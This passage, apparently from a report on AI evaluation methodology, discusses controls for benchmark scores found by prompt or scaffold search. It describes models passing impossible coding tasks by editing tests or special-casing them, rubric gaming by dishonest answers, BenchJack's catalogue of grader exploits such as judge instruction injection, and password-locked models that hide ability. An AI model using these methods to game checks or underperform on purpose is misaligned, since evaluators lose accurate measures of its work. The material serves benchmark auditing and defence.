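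Zhu and colleagues call this an overestimate of 38%, which is true of the do-nothing agent. The GPT-4o agent scored only 35% in total, so its inflation must be smaller. The control identifies tasks that don't distinguish a careful refusal from an empty reply, but it doesn't measure how much to subtract from every agent's score.

Some developers now publish a do-nothing baseline. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several online services, a do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks. This gives little reassurance to an evaluator who searches for high scores, because a do-nothing agent isn't optimized against the grader. On AlpacaEval, constant answers, which were the same for every prompt, beat real models after researchers tuned them against the judge.

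A negative control should therefore use the same search as the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each task and counts it as solved if the grader accepts any of them. The evaluator then makes 100 attempts at each of 40 impossible tasks, and the grader accepts something on six. The search produces a false success on about 15% of tasks that the model can't do. If it marks 60% of the real tasks as solved, and never misses a task the model did solve, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true rate of

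(0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 53%.

Both rates count tasks after a full search, as the formula requires. The estimate still assumes that impossible tasks produce false successes as often as ordinary tasks that the model fails. It is also imprecise, because six false successes in 40 tasks are compatible with a rate from 6% to 30%, which puts true success between 43% and 58%. Even if the grader had accepted nothing on the 40 tasks, the false success rate could be as high as 7%.

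### Coding tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes coding tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark uses 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

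The instructions told each model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passes the tests has almost certainly broken these instructions, so nobody has to read the transcript to decide whether it cheated.

A language model wrote the altered tests, and some of its changes didn't work. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran both the official fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and dropped any change that let either one pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems, so they couldn't check those this way.

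GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Passes were much rarer on the LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. All these models are now more than a year old.

The models cheated by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised a particular test, returned different answers to repeated calls, or produced objects that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the test files read-only therefore stopped much more of the cheating by Opus 4.1 than by the OpenAI models.

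The evaluator's choices changed the rates a great deal.

| Change | Tasks | Pass rate on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% |
| Looser instructions instead of strict | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 66%; Opus 4.1: 50% to 55% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average: 33% to 38% |
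| Option to stop and alert a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
| Hidden tests | Both SWE-bench versions | Near zero, but honest performance also fell |

The first row shows a risk of searching over prompts. On the original, solvable LiveCodeBench problems, the loosest and strictest instructions gave scores that did not differ significantly. An evaluator who compared prompts only on those scores could easily have kept one under which GPT-5 cheats on nine in ten impossible tasks. Searching over scaffolds is riskier, because on SWE-bench a scaffold with more tools raised both honest performance and cheating. An evaluator who keeps the highest-scoring scaffold will therefore tend to keep the one that encourages more cheating.

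To use this design in a search, an evaluator could make an impossible version of each development task and run every candidate prompt and scaffold on both versions. If one scaffold scores 62% on the ordinary tasks and 30% on the impossible ones, and another scores 58% and 3%, the second is probably the better choice. The evaluator should keep some impossible tasks out of the search and use them only to test the winner. Otherwise the search may select a configuration that cheats in ways the other impossible tasks don't reveal.

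The pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't measure the share of ordinary passes that are false. Models often don't need to cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, though its scoring also restored edited test files. Impossible tasks may themselves provoke cheating, because every honest attempt fails. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones.

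A pass also may not always indicate cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, few passes remained, and most of those seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. *ImpossibleBench* lists among its limitations that it covers only Python and one kind of cheating. The benchmark measures gaming by the model, so it would not detect a test suite that accepts buggy programs written without any attempt to cheat, or a judge that prefers long laboratory plans.

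### Open-ended questions with no supportable answer

An evaluator can test a judge of written answers with questions that the available evidence cannot settle. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 such questions, each with a small set of documents and a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. One language model writes a scoring rubric from the question and documents, a second writes an answer designed to score well on the rubric, and a third marks that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

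One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. On one criterion, the generated rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, which wrongly treats the lack of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one scored 36.

Across 150 questions, rubrics from 11 models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed 36% of the time, and 22% after the researchers told it to reward faithful use of the evidence. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed on those 45 questions.

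An evaluator could test the laboratory judge in the same way, by describing a failed procedure that can't be fixed with the equipment listed. The correct response would be to say so. The test also needs solvable problems, because a judge that rewarded every refusal would do perfectly on the impossible ones. Qin and colleagues include 48 answerable questions for this reason.

It is hard to decide whether an open-ended answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues also used a language model for this, and tested how much the choice of model mattered. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This control depends on another fallible judge, whereas in coding a program decides whether an impossible task has passed. It is therefore better for comparing rubrics under one fixed judge than for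 estimating an error rate.

### Auditing benchmarks by trying to break them

Researchers can use impossible tasks to measure how often a particular model games the grader. They can also audit the grader for ways to game it, whether or not any model has used them. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, described an agent that attacked the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving a single task, the agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

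Members of the same team then published BenchJack, a tool for such audits, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). BenchJack guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, noting each point where the scoring software relies on something the tested model controls. It then looks for eight types of flaw and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official software. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a tested model, and may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

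| Type of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak isolation | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can interfere with scoring |
| Leaked answers | The model can reach the reference solutions |
| Running submitted text as code | The grader executes something the model wrote |
| Instructions to the judge | An LLM judge obeys text inside the answer it is marking |
| Loose text matching | A vague or overlong answer happens to contain the right words |
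| Gaps in scoring logic | Some cases earn credit without a real check |
| Trusting the model's evidence | The grader relies on results that the model could have altered |
| Excess permissions | The model has more access than the task requires |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in 10 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. Its exploits passed nearly every task on nine of them and fewer than 90% of tasks on the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is, since one flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that each affect one.

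These rates also depend on the auditor's skill. The April audit used exploits to pass 73% of OSWorld tasks, and the later audit passed over 90%. The two audits may have used different methods, but the earlier figure was not the most that an exploit could achieve.

A benchmark that an auditor can break completely may still give fairly accurate scores. BenchJack passed nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI detected successful cheating there in very few runs. An auditor reads the scoring code and tries to defeat it, while an evaluator tuning prompts usually sees only scores and may never find the same exploit. Tuning can also find exploits that an audit for security flaws could easily miss, such as the contract-review prompt that raised its score with a block of standard terms by exploiting a judge's preferences. BenchJack's findings on judges that obey instructions and on loose text matching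 were among its least severe, but an evaluator who tunes written answers should worry about both.

Some flaws do inflate the scores of ordinary agents. Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites with known vulnerabilities. For one kind of attack, the grader searched the database log for a certain command but didn't check that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another, agents passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach a server directly when they were supposed to make the website contact it. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10 percentage points.

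### Repairing what an audit finds

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the exploitable share fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. The others tended to have basic design problems that a patch can't fix, such as running the model's code and the grader in the same process.

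The researchers continued with four benchmarks that had sounder designs: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is good evidence that repeated repair works better than a single patch, at least for benchmarks without a fatal design flaw.

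A count of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The same coding agent, Claude Code, wrote both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles. A different auditor or a long search that rewards any rise in score might find more. Repairs can also make a grader too strict, so an evaluator should rerun the positive controls after each round of repairs.

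### Positive controls

The simplest positive control is to run a known correct solution through the grader. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver that properly completes each task, to show that the task can be done and that the grader will accept the result. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered the measured score of UI-TARS, then the leading open agent on the benchmark, by 28 points on those 46 tasks. Running known solutions before each evaluation would reveal such faults.

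A single reference solution tests only whether the grader accepts that solution. The SWE-bench Verified tests that require a particular function name would pass this check, because the official fix uses that name. A better control uses several correct solutions written by different people. For the laboratory judge, these should include short, plainly written plans that work, since a judge that favours length and polish is most likely to reject those.

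Evaluators can test the whole procedure by rerunning it on a reference model. Suppose experts have established that an older model completes 30 of 100 tasks under a fixed search. If the same model and search now score 45, the grader has probably become more lenient or the setup is leaking answers. If they score 15, the grader may be rejecting good work or a tool may be broken. This test can't show whether the grader is accurate on a newer model, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

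These controls don't show whether the search has brought out everything a model can do. To test that, an evaluator needs a model with a known amount of hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, with the models' password-enabled scores as the target.

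They used further training instead of prompt search. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Even good examples left a large gap on one task, which was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Without good examples, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the model's starting attempts were good enough.

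An evaluator could run a prompt or scaffold search on a locked model in the same way. If the search's best score is far below the score with the password, the search would probably miss real ability in other models too. The evaluator should also run the same search with the password included. If the model scores higher without the password, a flaw in the grader is a likely cause, because the unlocked model should do at least as well. The main weakness of this control is that the researchers hid the ability deliberately. Ability that is hard to elicit for other reasons may be easier or harder to recover, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that elicitation by training doesn't show how much tools and scaffolds would add.

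### A minimal report for an evaluation that used search

Published evaluations often leave out information readers need to judge a score found by search. Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Zhu's team recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, baseline comparisons and a numerical estimate of the effect of any flaw that can't be fixed. Wang and colleagues' checklist requires running every task with empty responses, and Qin and colleagues want failure rates published with the method used to verify them.

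The list below combines these recommendations with the labelling methods for correcting a score. It does not appear in this form in any of the sources. The right-hand column applies it to the laboratory plans, with invented numbers.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Everything tried, and how the winner was chosen | 50 prompts with 20 plans each; kept the prompt with the most accepted plans; no revision after seeing scores |
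| Result of rerunning the winner | Judge accepted 60 of 100 new plans |
| Grader error on the winner's outputs | Experts found that 12 of 30 accepted plans and 3 of 30 rejected plans would work |
| Corrected success rate | 28%, plus or minus 12 points |
| Negative control with the same search | On problems that no plan could fix, the judge accepted 9 of 20 plans from the best prompt |
| Positive control | Judge accepted 8 of 10 plans known to work |

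The corrected rate is 0.60 × 12/30 + 0.40 × 3/30 = 0.28. An evaluator who can run only one check should label the winner's outputs, because those labels measure the error directly, while relying on a control means assuming that the grader behaves the same way on artificial cases.

The count in the first row is the easiest to get wrong. If someone informally tried 30 prompts before the recorded search began, and the results shaped the 50 that followed, the count should include all 80. It should also include abandoned scaffolds and any rounds in which someone rewrote the prompt after reading the judge's comments.
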